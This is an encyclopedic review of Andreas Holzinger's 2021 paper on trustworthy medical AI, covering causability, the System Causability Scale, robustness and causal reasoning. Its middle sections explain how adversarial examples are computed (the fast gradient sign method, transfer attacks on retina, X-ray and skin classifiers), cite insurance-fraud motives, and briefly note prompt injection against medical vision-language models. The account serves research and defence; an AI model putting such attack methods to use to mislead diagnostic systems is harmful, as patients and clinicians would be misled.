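# Andreas Holzinger's "The Next Frontier: AI We Can Really Trust" (2021)

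## The paper and the work behind it, 2016 to 2020

Andreas Holzinger's *The Next Frontier: AI We Can Really Trust* (2021) is a 14-page position paper on what would make artificial intelligence (AI) trustworthy in fields that affect human life, especially medicine. Holzinger, a computer scientist, argues that the most powerful models, which come from statistical learning (fitting a model to patterns in data, without built-in knowledge of what causes them), are fragile and hard to explain. He proposes combining them with explicit knowledge, explanations that people can understand and, for certain tasks, the participation of a human expert. The paper reports no new experiments but draws on several years of his group's work on whether a person can improve an algorithm by intervening while it runs, and how to measure whether an explanation has helped the person who receives it.

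The paper appears on pages 427 to 440 of *Machine Learning and Principles and Practice of Knowledge Discovery in Databases* (2021), edited by Michael Kamp and colleagues. The volume contains workshop papers from ECML PKDD, a European conference on machine learning and data mining held online in September 2021. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists the paper first under the workshop on eXplainable Knowledge Discovery in Data Mining (*PKDD/ECML 2021*). ResponsibleML had announced Holzinger as that workshop's keynote speaker in its *Call for papers* (2021), so the paper is probably the written version of his lecture.

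Holzinger presented the same position to a second audience that December. The schedule of XAI4Debugging, a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, lists him as an invited speaker. The abstract of his talk, *Explainability and robustness*, matches the paper's almost sentence for sentence, including the reservation that a human expert helps sometimes but not always.

Holzinger earned doctorates in cognitive science in 1998 and computer science in 2003, both from universities in Graz, Austria, according to the biographical note to another article by Holzinger (2021). By 2021 he headed the Human-Centered AI Lab at the Medical University of Graz and held a visiting professorship at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Canada. In scilog's *Human-centred artificial intelligence*, a profile from the Austrian Science Fund, he recalls suggesting in a lecture at Carnegie Mellon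 University about a decade earlier that human intervention be added to AI applications. The response disappointed him because researchers at the time wanted full automation. The fund later granted 393,000 euros to his four-year project on explainable AI in medicine, which began in 2019.

### Black boxes and glass boxes

A glass-box model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to result. The usual example is a small decision tree, which might branch on whether a patient smokes, then on whether blood pressure exceeds some value, and end in a prediction. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) also count linear regression and fuzzy inference systems as glass-box models. They call such models ante-hoc because the designers build in the explanation from the start.

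A black-box model offers no such view. In a deep neural network, each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes on a transformed value. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but a doctor can't work out from millions of numbers why the network classified a particular scan as malignant.

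Post-hoc methods are meant to explain a model's output after the model has produced it. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a single case by fitting a simple model, such as a linear one, that imitates the black box for inputs close to that case. The explanation holds only for those inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, Holzinger's example in the 2021 paper, starts from the network's output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it. Every pixel receives a share, and software can display the shares as a heat map. The map shows which regions contributed to the score, but a pathologist still has to work out why those regions matter and whether they should.

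Holzinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 of an inherent tension between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning as the most accurate and least transparent method and decision trees as clear but less accurate. Their own survey of methods includes a counterexample by Rich Caruana and colleagues, who applied additive models, which sum the effects of single variables and pairs of variables, to data on hundreds of thousands of patients. These models were about as accurate as the best opaque methods, which suggests that the tension is common but not inevitable. When a transparent model does equally well, there is little reason to build a black box and explain it later. The 2021 paper gives little space to the option of using a transparent model from the start.

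### Trust and trustworthy AI

Holzinger separates trust from trustworthy AI. Trust is a person's belief or assessment. It is always subjective, varies with the situation, decays over time, and does not pass reliably from one party to the next. A patient who trusts a doctor, for example, may still not trust a program that the doctor trusts. Trustworthy AI has certain properties, and Holzinger's list of them includes security, safety, privacy, fairness, accountability, auditability and environmental well-being. He puts most weight on robustness (a model's ability to keep giving correct results when its input is disturbed or its setting changes) and on explainability.

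People's trust in a system can differ from how trustworthy it is. A clinician may trust a poor program because its screen looks professional, or give up on a good one after a single memorable error. The paper does not explore such cases. Holzinger expects explainability and robustness to promote trust, which is plausible. But more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy, and a persuasive explanation can raise trust in one that is not.

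### A snake game for artificial ants

Holzinger's case for involving experts goes back to a 2016 article in which he asked when health informatics needs a human-in-the-loop, meaning a person who takes part in a model's learning or decisions. People usually prepare the data or interpret the results, but he wanted them to be part of the algorithm while it runs. He wanted this especially where data are scarce or messy, because people often generalise better from a few examples than statistical models do.

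In an experiment published in 2018, his group tested the idea on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits every point on a map once. Twenty points already allow about 60 quadrillion different tours, and nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. Programmers therefore often settle for methods that find good tours, which may not be the shortest.

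One of these methods imitates ants, which mark their paths with a scent called pheromone. At the start, every edge (the direct line between two points) carries the same amount of simulated pheromone. Each simulated ant then builds a complete tour. At every step the program draws the ant's next edge at random, and an edge's chance is proportional to

τ^α × (1/d)^β

where τ is the pheromone on the edge and d its length. The group set α to 1 and β to 2, so doubling the pheromone doubles an edge's weight in the draw, and halving the length quadruples it. After each round the program adds pheromone to the edges of good tours and lets a little evaporate everywhere. Edges that belong to good tours gain weight over many rounds, and later ants use them more often. The group chose a variant that keeps pheromone between an upper and a lower limit, which stops an early, mediocre tour from taking over.

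The human took part through a computer game, Traveling Snakesman, in which players steered a snake across the screen to eat all the apples as fast as they could. Each apple stood for a point. The ant program ran five rounds and waited. Each time the snake ate an apple, the program multiplied the pheromone on the edge the snake had just travelled by a factor of 5 and ran five more rounds, until no apples remained. By the formula above, this had about the same effect as shrinking the edge to 45 per cent of its length. The players did not know that they were influencing the program. The group chose the factor by trial, after finding that doubling the pheromone made no significant difference and that with factors above 5 a player's mistakes did too much damage.

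Twenty-six students played 95 games on three prepared graphs. For every game the group also ran the ant program on its own.

| Graph | Mean tour length, ants alone | Mean tour length, ants with a player | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,489,802 | 4,376,091 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 36,281,285 | 35,839,125 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 44,247,654 | 43,233,334 | 2.3% |

The gains are small but statistically significant on all three graphs, though the tests somewhat overstate the significance because the 95 games came from 26 people and so are not independent observations. On two of the graphs, the shortest tour came from a game with a player. The players' own routes were longer than the tours the combination produced, so the students were not simply better than the ants. The group guessed that people see the overall shape of a good route at first glance, which the ants cannot do because they move edge by edge.

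For medicine, the experiment supports only the narrow claim that a person's input can improve an algorithm while it runs, even if the person has never heard of the algorithm. It does not show whether a physician's knowledge would do the same, because the players used no specialist knowledge. They were students judging a flat map by eye, a task that untrained people are known to do well. Anyone can check a tour by adding up its length, whereas a disputed diagnosis may have no agreed right answer. The ant program also had every distance in advance and learned nothing from patient data. The experiment compared the program with human input only to the same program running alone, so it does not show how either version would perform against the strongest route-finding software.

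### Causability

Unlike the snake players, a physician who has to accept or reject a machine's finding cannot remain ignorant of the algorithm. In 2019 Holzinger and colleagues turned to what an explanation does for the person who receives it. They coined the word causability for the extent to which an explanation brings a human expert to "a specified level of causal understanding". They proposed to judge this by how effective, efficient and satisfying the explanation is for that expert in a particular setting.

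This wording is modeled on usability, an established measure of how well people can reach their goals with a product, which uses the same three criteria. For explanations, effectiveness means an adequate level of detail, efficiency means taking as little time and effort as possible, and satisfaction means that the user found the explanation helpful for the decision. By contrast, Holzinger uses "explainability" in a technical sense, to mean showing which parts of an input or model contributed to a result. The 2019 article describes explainability as a property of a system and causability as a property of a person, a distinction the group has often repeated.

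That formula is a little loose. The definition measures an explanation for a given person in a given context, so causability is a relation among the three rather than a personal trait. The same heat map over a tissue slide may give a liver specialist a good deal of causal understanding and a patient none. Holzinger's restatement in the 2021 paper keeps this relation, drops the three usability criteria and includes laypeople as well as experts.

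Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, expressed the idea in symbols. A statement s, such as a diagnosis, is a function s = f(r, k, c) of representations r of the case, existing knowledge k and context c. Human statements are based on a human model, m_h, and machine statements on a machine model, m_m. Explainability concerns only the machine's representations and m_m. Causability also requires a connection to m_h, either because the machine's explanation rests on a causal model or because somebody defines a mapping between m_m and m_h. Most machine-learning algorithms contain no causal model, so they need the mapping, which the article calls for but does not construct.

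A liver pathology case in the 2019 article illustrates how hard the mapping would be. The group asked an experienced pathologist to explain a diagnosis of fatty liver inflammation of the kind that alcohol causes. The pathologist listed about a dozen findings, including fatty change in an estimated 30 per cent of the tissue, ballooned liver cells and slight scarring around the veins. Unlike a bright patch on a heat map, each finding is a named feature with a place in the pathologist's understanding of the disease. But the list doesn't show how much weight the pathologist gave each finding. According to the article, the weights and causal relations are part of a model the expert acquired through training and experience, and experts sometimes cannot explain their decisions at all. Researchers therefore have only part of the human model to compare with a machine's explanation.

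### The System Causability Scale

Holzinger and colleagues ended the 2019 article by calling for a way to measure causability, and the 2020 article presents one, the System Causability Scale (SCS). Its format comes from the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire that John Brooke created in 1986 at the Digital Equipment Corporation. A user rates ten statements about an explanation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50.

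As an illustration, one physician from the Ottawa Hospital rated the Framingham risk tool, a widely used calculator that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from sex, age, smoking, cholesterol, blood pressure and treatment for high blood pressure.

| Statement, in short | Rating |
|---|---|
| 1. The data included all relevant known causal factors | 3 |
| 2. I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
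| 3. I could change the level of detail | 5 |
| 4. I needed no support to understand them | 5 |
| 5. They helped me to understand causality | 5 |
| 6. I could use them with what I already knew | 3 |
| 7. I found no inconsistencies between them | 5 |
| 8. Most people would learn to understand them quickly | 3 |
| 9. I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 |
| 10. They arrived in a timely and efficient manner | 5 |

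The ratings sum to 43, which gives a score of 43/50, or 0.86. This is easy to misread as 86 per cent, but the scale does not start at zero. No rating can fall below 1, so the lowest possible score is 10/50, or 0.2, and a user who answers "neutral" throughout scores 0.6. Rescaled to start at zero, the physician's score would be 33/40, or 0.825.

The fifth rating, where the physician gave the Framingham tool 5 out of 5 for help in understanding causality, is more revealing than the total. The tool is a statistical model derived from records of who developed heart disease. It outputs a probability and doesn't show how the disease arises or how far this patient's risk would have fallen with lower blood pressure. The physician probably still rated it highly because doctors already know what smoking does to arteries and can read that knowledge into the list of inputs. The scale therefore measures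 perceived understanding, and Holzinger and colleagues themselves present it as a measure of how useful the user perceives an explanation to be. Checking whether the understanding is real would require a test, such as having users predict how the tool's estimate changes for an altered patient.

The wording of the statements also pushes scores up. Brooke's questionnaire alternates favourable and unfavourable statements, so a person who agrees with everything scores 50 out of 100. All ten SCS statements are favourable, so the same person would score 0.8.

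Holzinger and colleagues themselves caution that such ratings are ordinal. A 4 ranks above a 3, but researchers cannot assume that the step from 3 to 4 equals the step from 1 to 2, and using the wrong statistics can lead to the wrong conclusion. Adding the ratings and dividing by 50 assumes equal steps. A more recent checklist for explanations in clinical software, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, avoids this problem by keeping ratings of relevance, coherence and actionability separate, on the grounds that their total means little beyond a general impression.

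Other researchers' use of the scale showed how much this matters. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied models that first predict features a person can recognise, such as a plaque on the skin, and then a diagnosis. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology gave an average SCS score of 0.68, and exactly 3, the neutral mark, on the causality statement. In a parallel study, 104 laypeople played blackjack with advice from a model. One group saw the suggested moves without any explanation and gave a score of 0.74, level with some of the groups that had explanations and could adjust them. Furby and colleagues point out that each player saw only one version and so could not compare, and ratings on the causality statement were slightly higher where there were explanations. Even so,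 if a scale meant to measure explanation quality gives 0.74 when there is no explanation, it must be measuring something else, perhaps satisfaction with the advice.

They also treated 0.68 as the average for the SCS. That figure comes from Brooke's questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 100 and has an average of 68. The 2020 article gives no average for the SCS, and without one a single score is hard to interpret. In *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations*, Alabi, Almangush and colleagues (2022) used the scale to ask 11 people, eight of them cancer or machine-learning researchers, about a tongue-cancer prognosis tool that Alabi's own group had built. The mean score was 0.74, which they took as evidence of good explanations. The blackjack players produced the same figure with no explanation to rate. The tasks and the people differ too much for a direct comparison, but the match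 is a reason not to interpret the score by itself.

The statements are in some doubt too. For an Italian version, Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, asked 15 experts which of the ten were necessary. They calculated a ratio for each statement, which is 1 if every expert calls it necessary and 0 if half of them do. They dropped statement 8, which scored only 0.08. The statement on causality scored 0.55, above their threshold of 0.49 but the lowest of the nine they kept, which is a weak result for a scale of causal understanding. They left it to others to test whether the same user would give the same ratings a month later.

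## 2021: why the paper finds statistical learning insufficient

Holzinger's interest in experts and explanations follows from the limits he sees in statistical learning. In the 2021 paper he criticizes it on four grounds. Its methods assume a kind of data that hospitals rarely have. Its models need large training sets, and small changes to the input mislead them. The models also learn correlations, which do not show what causes what.

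### Data from a changing source

Much of statistical learning assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that examples are drawn separately from one unchanging source. Medical images seldom meet this assumption. For example, a widely used collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health holds 112,120 images from only 30,805 patients, and X-rays of the same patient are not independent. If one is in the training set and another is in the test set, a model can score well partly by recognising the patient. Researchers can prevent this by keeping all of a patient's images in the same set.

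Distribution shift, where the source of the data changes, has no such easy fix. A hospital may buy a new scanner or use a model trained at another hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the second case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, including the collection just mentioned. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia and tested them on images from other sites. Performance varied, so a good score at the training hospital did not guarantee one elsewhere.

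In a cruder example from the pandemic, most published models for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays used non-COVID images from a database of children aged one to five in Guangzhou, China, according to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, an article from Lombardy. If the COVID patients are adults, a model can score well by telling adults from small children. This correlation between age and diagnosis holds in the training data but is useless on a ward where every patient is an adult, and adding more X-rays of small children would only strengthen it.

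The same example shows why Holzinger connects poor generalisation with causes. A model that relied on what the virus does to the lungs would be more likely to keep working when moved to the ward. He accepts correlation only as an intermediate step towards causal understanding, although medical AI has long based decisions on it. Suppose doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients. The drug will then correlate with death even if it saves lives. A model can use that correlation to predict deaths, but a doctor who used it to choose treatments would withhold the drug from the people who need it.

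Holzinger repeats his 2016 point that people often need fewer examples than machines. People can make sense even of combinations they have never seen. Supervised learning needs many examples labeled with the right answers, and reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, needs too many trials. This need for data matters most for rare diseases, where a hospital may have only a handful of cases.

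### The loss at the worst disturbance

The paper's mathematics concerns the charge about small disturbances. It starts from a loss L(x, y; θ), a number that is low when a model with weights θ gives roughly the right answer y for the input x. Training aims to make the expected loss as small as possible:

E_(x,y)∼D [ L(x, y; θ) ]

Here D is the source of the cases and E is the average over them. A hospital cannot learn from this average how the model will do on cases from a different source. The average can also be low even when the loss is very large on inputs that D almost never produces. One such input is an adversarial example, which is an ordinary image with small changes calculated to make the model misclassify it.

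To measure resistance to this, researchers take the loss at the worst disturbance δ from an allowed set Δ:

E_(x,y)∼D [ max_(δ∈Δ) L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Δ might contain every change that alters each pixel's value by at most 0.02, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One finds the most harmful change in Δ for each case, then averages the resulting losses. Adversarial training does this in practice by repeatedly finding a harmful change and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss it causes. It takes longer than ordinary training because every adjustment requires a new search.

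The formula is narrower than Holzinger's broad sense of robustness. It accounts only for the changes included in Δ and still averages over the same source D, so a model with a low adversarial loss may still fail at another hospital. Holzinger notes that the right choice of Δ depends on the field and gives this as one reason to involve a human expert.

### The fast gradient sign method

For a large network, trying every change in Δ is impossible. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a shortcut that needs only one step:

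δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is again the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and the step size ε sets how much each pixel's brightness changes. Backpropagation, which networks already use in training to work out weight changes, also computes this gradient.

Holzinger's equation, ε = sign(∇ₓJ), omits the step size and uses the step size's usual symbol, ε, for the disturbance. Taken literally, the equation would change nearly every pixel by 1, the full range from black to white, and ruin the image. The attack is alarming because the step size can be tiny. In their best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues set it to 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.

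Such tiny changes can matter because their effects add up. Suppose a model scores an image of a mole by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding the results. The score is −1, which a standard conversion, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns into a 27 per cent probability of cancer. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.02 brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others. Each change raises the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, so 10,000 of them raise it by 2.0, to +1, and the probability of cancer rises to 73 per cent.

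If each pixel instead gets brighter or darker at random, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical net change is √10,000 × 0.0002 = 0.02, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved, so the score stays close to −1 and the probability close to 27 per cent. The gap widens with more pixels, because the attacker's effect grows in proportion to their number and the random effect only with the square root of that number.

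The model in this example is linear, and Goodfellow and colleagues blame the weakness mainly on neural networks being nearly linear. Holzinger describes it as a failing of "non-linear" models. The difference matters for his wider case because his group gives a linear model as an example of a glass box, and such a model can be fragile even though people can follow it easily. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a simple logistic regression, the kind of model in the calculation above, that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

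### Salt-and-pepper noise and the melanoma figure

Holzinger repeatedly describes adversarial disturbances as "salt-and-pepper noise", which is engineers' term for black and white specks at random pixels, such as a faulty sensor might produce. But the attack he presents typically changes almost every pixel very slightly, in calculated directions.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which Holzinger cites, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues computed changes to images of handwritten digits that reduced accuracy to 0 per cent. Much stronger random noise only reduced it to 51 per cent. Training on random noise also gives little protection against such attacks. A network tested by Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 89.4 per cent of their adversarial digits. Training with random changes of the same size only reduced this to 86.2 per cent, whereas adversarial training reduced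 it to 17.9 per cent.

The paper's illustration, a skin lesion whose diagnosis flips, has the same problem. According to the caption, a change to "just a few pixels" can turn a malignant melanoma benign and vice versa. Holzinger refers readers to Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*. Their figure shows a benign mole, which the model correctly calls benign with over 99 per cent confidence. After the attack the model calls it malignant with 100 per cent confidence. Finlayson and colleagues stress that the added noise is "not random" and has almost no chance of arising by accident. (Holzinger's text also speaks of a "benign melanoma", but melanoma is by definition a cancer.)

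Some attacks change very few pixels. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that changing a single pixel caused a model to classify some melanomas as ordinary moles. But the attacker still has to search for the right pixel.

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues had reported the experiments behind the mole figure a year earlier, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). They attacked three kinds of medical classifier. Their method, a stronger relative of the fast gradient sign method, takes 20 small steps and keeps the total change to any pixel within 0.02. They also calculated changes on one model and tried them on another, separately trained model.

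| Images | Accuracy, unaltered | Attack calculated on the same model | Attack calculated on another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chest X-ray | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

The last column means that an attacker does not need access to the hospital's own model. Finlayson and colleagues find several motives for an attack in American health insurance. For example, a dermatologist paid per operation could alter photographs so that an insurer's software approves the removal of harmless moles. In 2019 they knew of no attack this sophisticated in actual health care. They also warn against concluding from adversarial examples that models are inaccurate or unreliable as such.

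Holzinger tends towards that conclusion when he treats the attacks as a sign of how models cope with messy hospital data. Fraud is a security problem, and a hospital can partly address it by storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the camera takes it. That doesn't help with blur, a new scanner or a different patient population. The relevant evidence for those problems is the pneumonia study and tests with ordinary image faults, which Holzinger mentions only briefly.

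### What robustness costs

Holzinger takes his definition of robustness from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which also contains both loss formulas. He does not discuss the claim in that paper's title, that a model may have to give up ordinary accuracy to become robust.

Tsipras and colleagues prove this for an invented task. A model has to tell two classes apart using one strong clue and thousands of faint ones. The strong clue is right 95 per cent of the time, and each faint clue is barely better than a guess. With 10,000 faint clues, averaging them can give more than 99 per cent accuracy, so a model trained in the ordinary way relies on them. But an attacker who shifts every faint clue slightly reverses their average, as with the pixels above. A model that uses only the strong clue gets 95 per cent with or without the attack. If a model's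 ordinary error rate on this task is e, its accuracy under attack cannot exceed 19 × e. A model that is ordinarily right 99 per cent of the time is therefore right at most 19 per cent of the time under attack. More training data cannot change this, because the limit comes from the task.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested whether real medical images resemble this task in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They altered training images so that one model misclassified each one as a randomly chosen class, then labelled the image with that class. To a specialist, the new training set would look like ordinary images with wrong labels. A second model trained only on these images still classified 59 per cent of unaltered tissue images correctly, where guessing would give 11 per cent. It must have learned from patterns that people cannot see but that carry information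 about the tissue.

Mouton and colleagues also compared ordinary with adversarial training. The accuracies below weight every class equally, and the corrupted images have faults such as blur, noise and altered contrast.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue, clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| Tissue, corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retina, clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
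| Retina, corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Under deliberate attack, the ordinary models fell to roughly zero, while the adversarially trained ones kept between 57 and 74 per cent. On these figures, adversarial training gives better overall results for tissue images only if more than about 37 per cent are corrupted, and for retinal scans only if more than about 24 per cent are. A laboratory with clean, standardised images would get worse results from it. The images were only 32 pixels wide and the faults were artificial, so the exact thresholds will not carry over to a clinic, but a clinic will still have to choose between better results on clean images and better results on corrupted ones.

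The omission weakens Holzinger's case, because he presents robustness as something to add without acknowledging its drawbacks. It also leaves him without a good argument that robustness and explainability, the two properties he most wants, may support each other. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust models respond to parts of an image that make more sense to people, and in Mouton and colleagues' kidney example, the robust model concentrated on the relevant anatomy.

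### How the charges stand in late 2026

Medical image models remain fragile, though some are much more so than others. *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on images altered by 40 kinds of disturbance, including salt-and-pepper noise. Five were vision-language models, which take in images and text together. In answering questions about scans, the general-purpose Gemini-2.5-flash was the most accurate on clean images, at 67.0 per cent, but lost 36.1 points on disturbed ones. MedGemma, a model built for medicine, lost only 3.1. Yet when MedGemma was given some extra training and asked to mark where something was in the image, its score fell from 65.4 to 22.3 per cent. For models that outline organs or tumours, nine of the 15 most damaging disturbances were specific to medical imaging, so a test using only general-purpose noise would miss many of them. The general-purpose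 models in this comparison are well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Deliberate attacks still work on models that haven't been trained to resist them. In *SafeMed-R1* (2025), medical vision-language models with ordinary training dropped to about 25 per cent accuracy under attack, while an adversarially trained one fell only from 91.47 to 84.45 per cent. Such resistance is a great improvement on 2018, at least against the type of attack tested. Attackers can now also target models that read text by inserting misleading words into the input, which is called prompt injection. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* reports that prompt injection had large effects on three leading models judging skin cancer, though it used only 52 images.

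Later work also supports the paper's criticism of the i.i.d. assumption. A review, *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), finds that models that do well on internal tests often struggle with rare conditions and with images from different scanners. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) exposes "critical weaknesses" in vision-language models using unmanipulated images of real but unusual anatomy, such as horseshoe kidneys, where the two kidneys have grown together.

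Holzinger's claim about learning from few examples has held up much less well. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and even the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 with the standard test setup and 99.9 per cent with one adapted to preserve its earlier reasoning. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels, which is evidence against the complaint that machines need far too many trials. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent in November, again only with an adapted setup.

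Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the September result to the setup. That seems too harsh, because human players remember what they were thinking a few moves ago, and a test that makes a model forget this measures something other than learning. A better objection is that these models had already trained on an enormous amount of data. They can now learn a new game from a few moves, but nobody has shown that a hospital could train one from scratch on data from a few dozen patients.

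Holzinger also wrote, citing the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, that using deep learning for deliberate, step-by-step reasoning was "still in its infancy". This was fair in 2021 but is now out of date. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions. The conjecture, open since the 1970s, says that if no single link holds two parts of a network together, one can choose closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.

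Other people, or a computer, can check a proof line by line. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, suspects that the newest models do best where such checks exist, and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. Diagnosis is often such a task, because its answers are disputed.

These scores have the least bearing on the paper's criticism about causation. In a puzzle game, a model can learn what causes what by pressing a button and observing the result. A model trained on patient records has data only on what doctors chose to do and what followed. However well it reasons, it cannot determine from those records alone whether the sickest patients died because of the drug or in spite of it.

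## 2021: causal explanations and expert knowledge as the remedy

Holzinger looks to experts for the causal knowledge that patient records lack. He wants them to question a model until they understand its results, then correct it with what they know about the disease.

### From heat maps to questions

Layer-wise relevance propagation produces its heat maps by dividing each unit's relevance among the units in the layer below. The simplest rule divides it in proportion to their contributions. If a unit with a relevance of 10 received a contribution of 3 from one unit and 2 from another, the first gets 6 and the second gets 4. A later version does something similar for graph neural networks, which take networks as input, such as networks of interacting proteins, instead of images.

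Nothing in this arithmetic refers to a disease. A heat map of a liver biopsy may highlight the ballooned cells, but it can look the same whether the network responded to their swelling, their pale colour or a staining fault in the same place. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) gives the example of a dog photograph for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Plass, Kargl and colleagues, including Holzinger, add in their 2023 review, *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, that different techniques often produce conflicting maps for the same image.

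Holzinger therefore wants an interface that lets experts ask "why" and "what if". *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine* (January 2021) gives two examples: "why are the cells smaller and closer together" and "what if the cells are slightly bigger". The answer to the second is a counterfactual, a statement of what the result would have been if something had been different. In the *GANterfactual* user study, non-experts found counterfactual images, which were altered to change the model's decision, more satisfying than heat maps, though this does not prove that they understood the explanations.

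### Pearl's three levels

Holzinger uses "causal" in the sense of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who distinguishes three levels of causal question. Holzinger and colleagues listed these levels in 2019, but the 2021 paper does not. An invented hospital illustrates how they differ. It has 100 severely ill and 100 mildly ill patients, and its doctors give a strong drug mainly to the severely ill.

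| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 40 of 80 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Mildly ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 41 of 100 (41%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

Association, written P(y | x), is the probability of outcome y among patients for whom x is true. Here 41 per cent of the patients who took the drug died, compared with 22 per cent of those who did not.

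Intervention, P(y | do(x), z), is the probability of y if doctors make x happen in patients with characteristics z. The drug lowers the death rate in both groups. If everyone received it, 27.5 per cent of all patients would die, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did. This calculation assumes that only severity affected both the choice of treatment and the risk of death.

A counterfactual, P(y_x | x′, y′), concerns what would have happened to someone for whom things actually went differently. Suppose a severely ill patient took the drug and survived. Would this patient have died without it? The death rates cannot settle this. Out of 100 severely ill patients, 70 would die without the drug and 50 with it. The drug may save 20 people and harm nobody, or it may save 50 and kill 30 who would otherwise have lived. Choosing between these possibilities requires knowledge of how the drug works.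 (Holzinger and colleagues word the general question as "Was Y the cause for X?", which reverses cause and effect, but their example, whether the treatment cured the patient, is correct.)

### Target trials, transportability and prediction invariance

For medical studies, Holzinger recommends three tools from a 2020 article by Prosperi and colleagues. One is the target trial, in which researchers describe the randomised trial they would like to run, including who could enter, which treatments they would compare and when follow-up would begin. They then select patients from existing records to imitate that trial as closely as possible. In the invented hospital, this means comparing severe cases with severe cases and mild with mild. The method cannot correct for something the doctors noticed but did not record.

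Transportability is about when researchers can apply an effect found in one population to another where they can only observe, not experiment. In the example, the drug prevents 20 deaths per 100 severe cases and 5 per 100 mild ones. At a second hospital, where only a tenth of patients are severely ill, it should prevent 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 deaths per 100 patients, instead of 12.5. This calculation is valid only if the drug works equally well within each severity group at both hospitals.

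Researchers can use prediction invariance when nobody yet knows the causal structure. They compare prediction models across several settings and keep those whose accuracy stays the same, because the true causal model should be among them. A COVID-19 model that relies on the patient's age would fail this test on a ward with only adults. But if every hospital in the comparison shares a misleading habit, a model that relies on it will pass.

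These tools address the causal problem directly, but Holzinger uses none of them in the algorithm he proposes for the expert's "what if" questions.

### The counterfactual graph

The algorithm starts with one patient and a similar patient whom the model classifies differently. It replaces the first patient's feature values with the second's until the prediction changes.

An invented patient is 62, with a systolic blood pressure of 160 and a cholesterol level of 6.5. The model is a decision forest, a set of decision trees that decides by majority vote. It has three very small trees. One votes for high risk if blood pressure is above 140, another if cholesterol is above 6, and the third if age is above 60. The nearest low-risk patient is 61, with a blood pressure of 130 and a cholesterol level of 5.

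| Step | Blood pressure | Cholesterol | Age | Votes for high risk | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 160 | 6.5 | 62 | 3 | High |
| Swap blood pressure | 130 | 6.5 | 62 | 2 | High |
| Swap cholesterol | 130 | 5 | 62 | 1 | Low |

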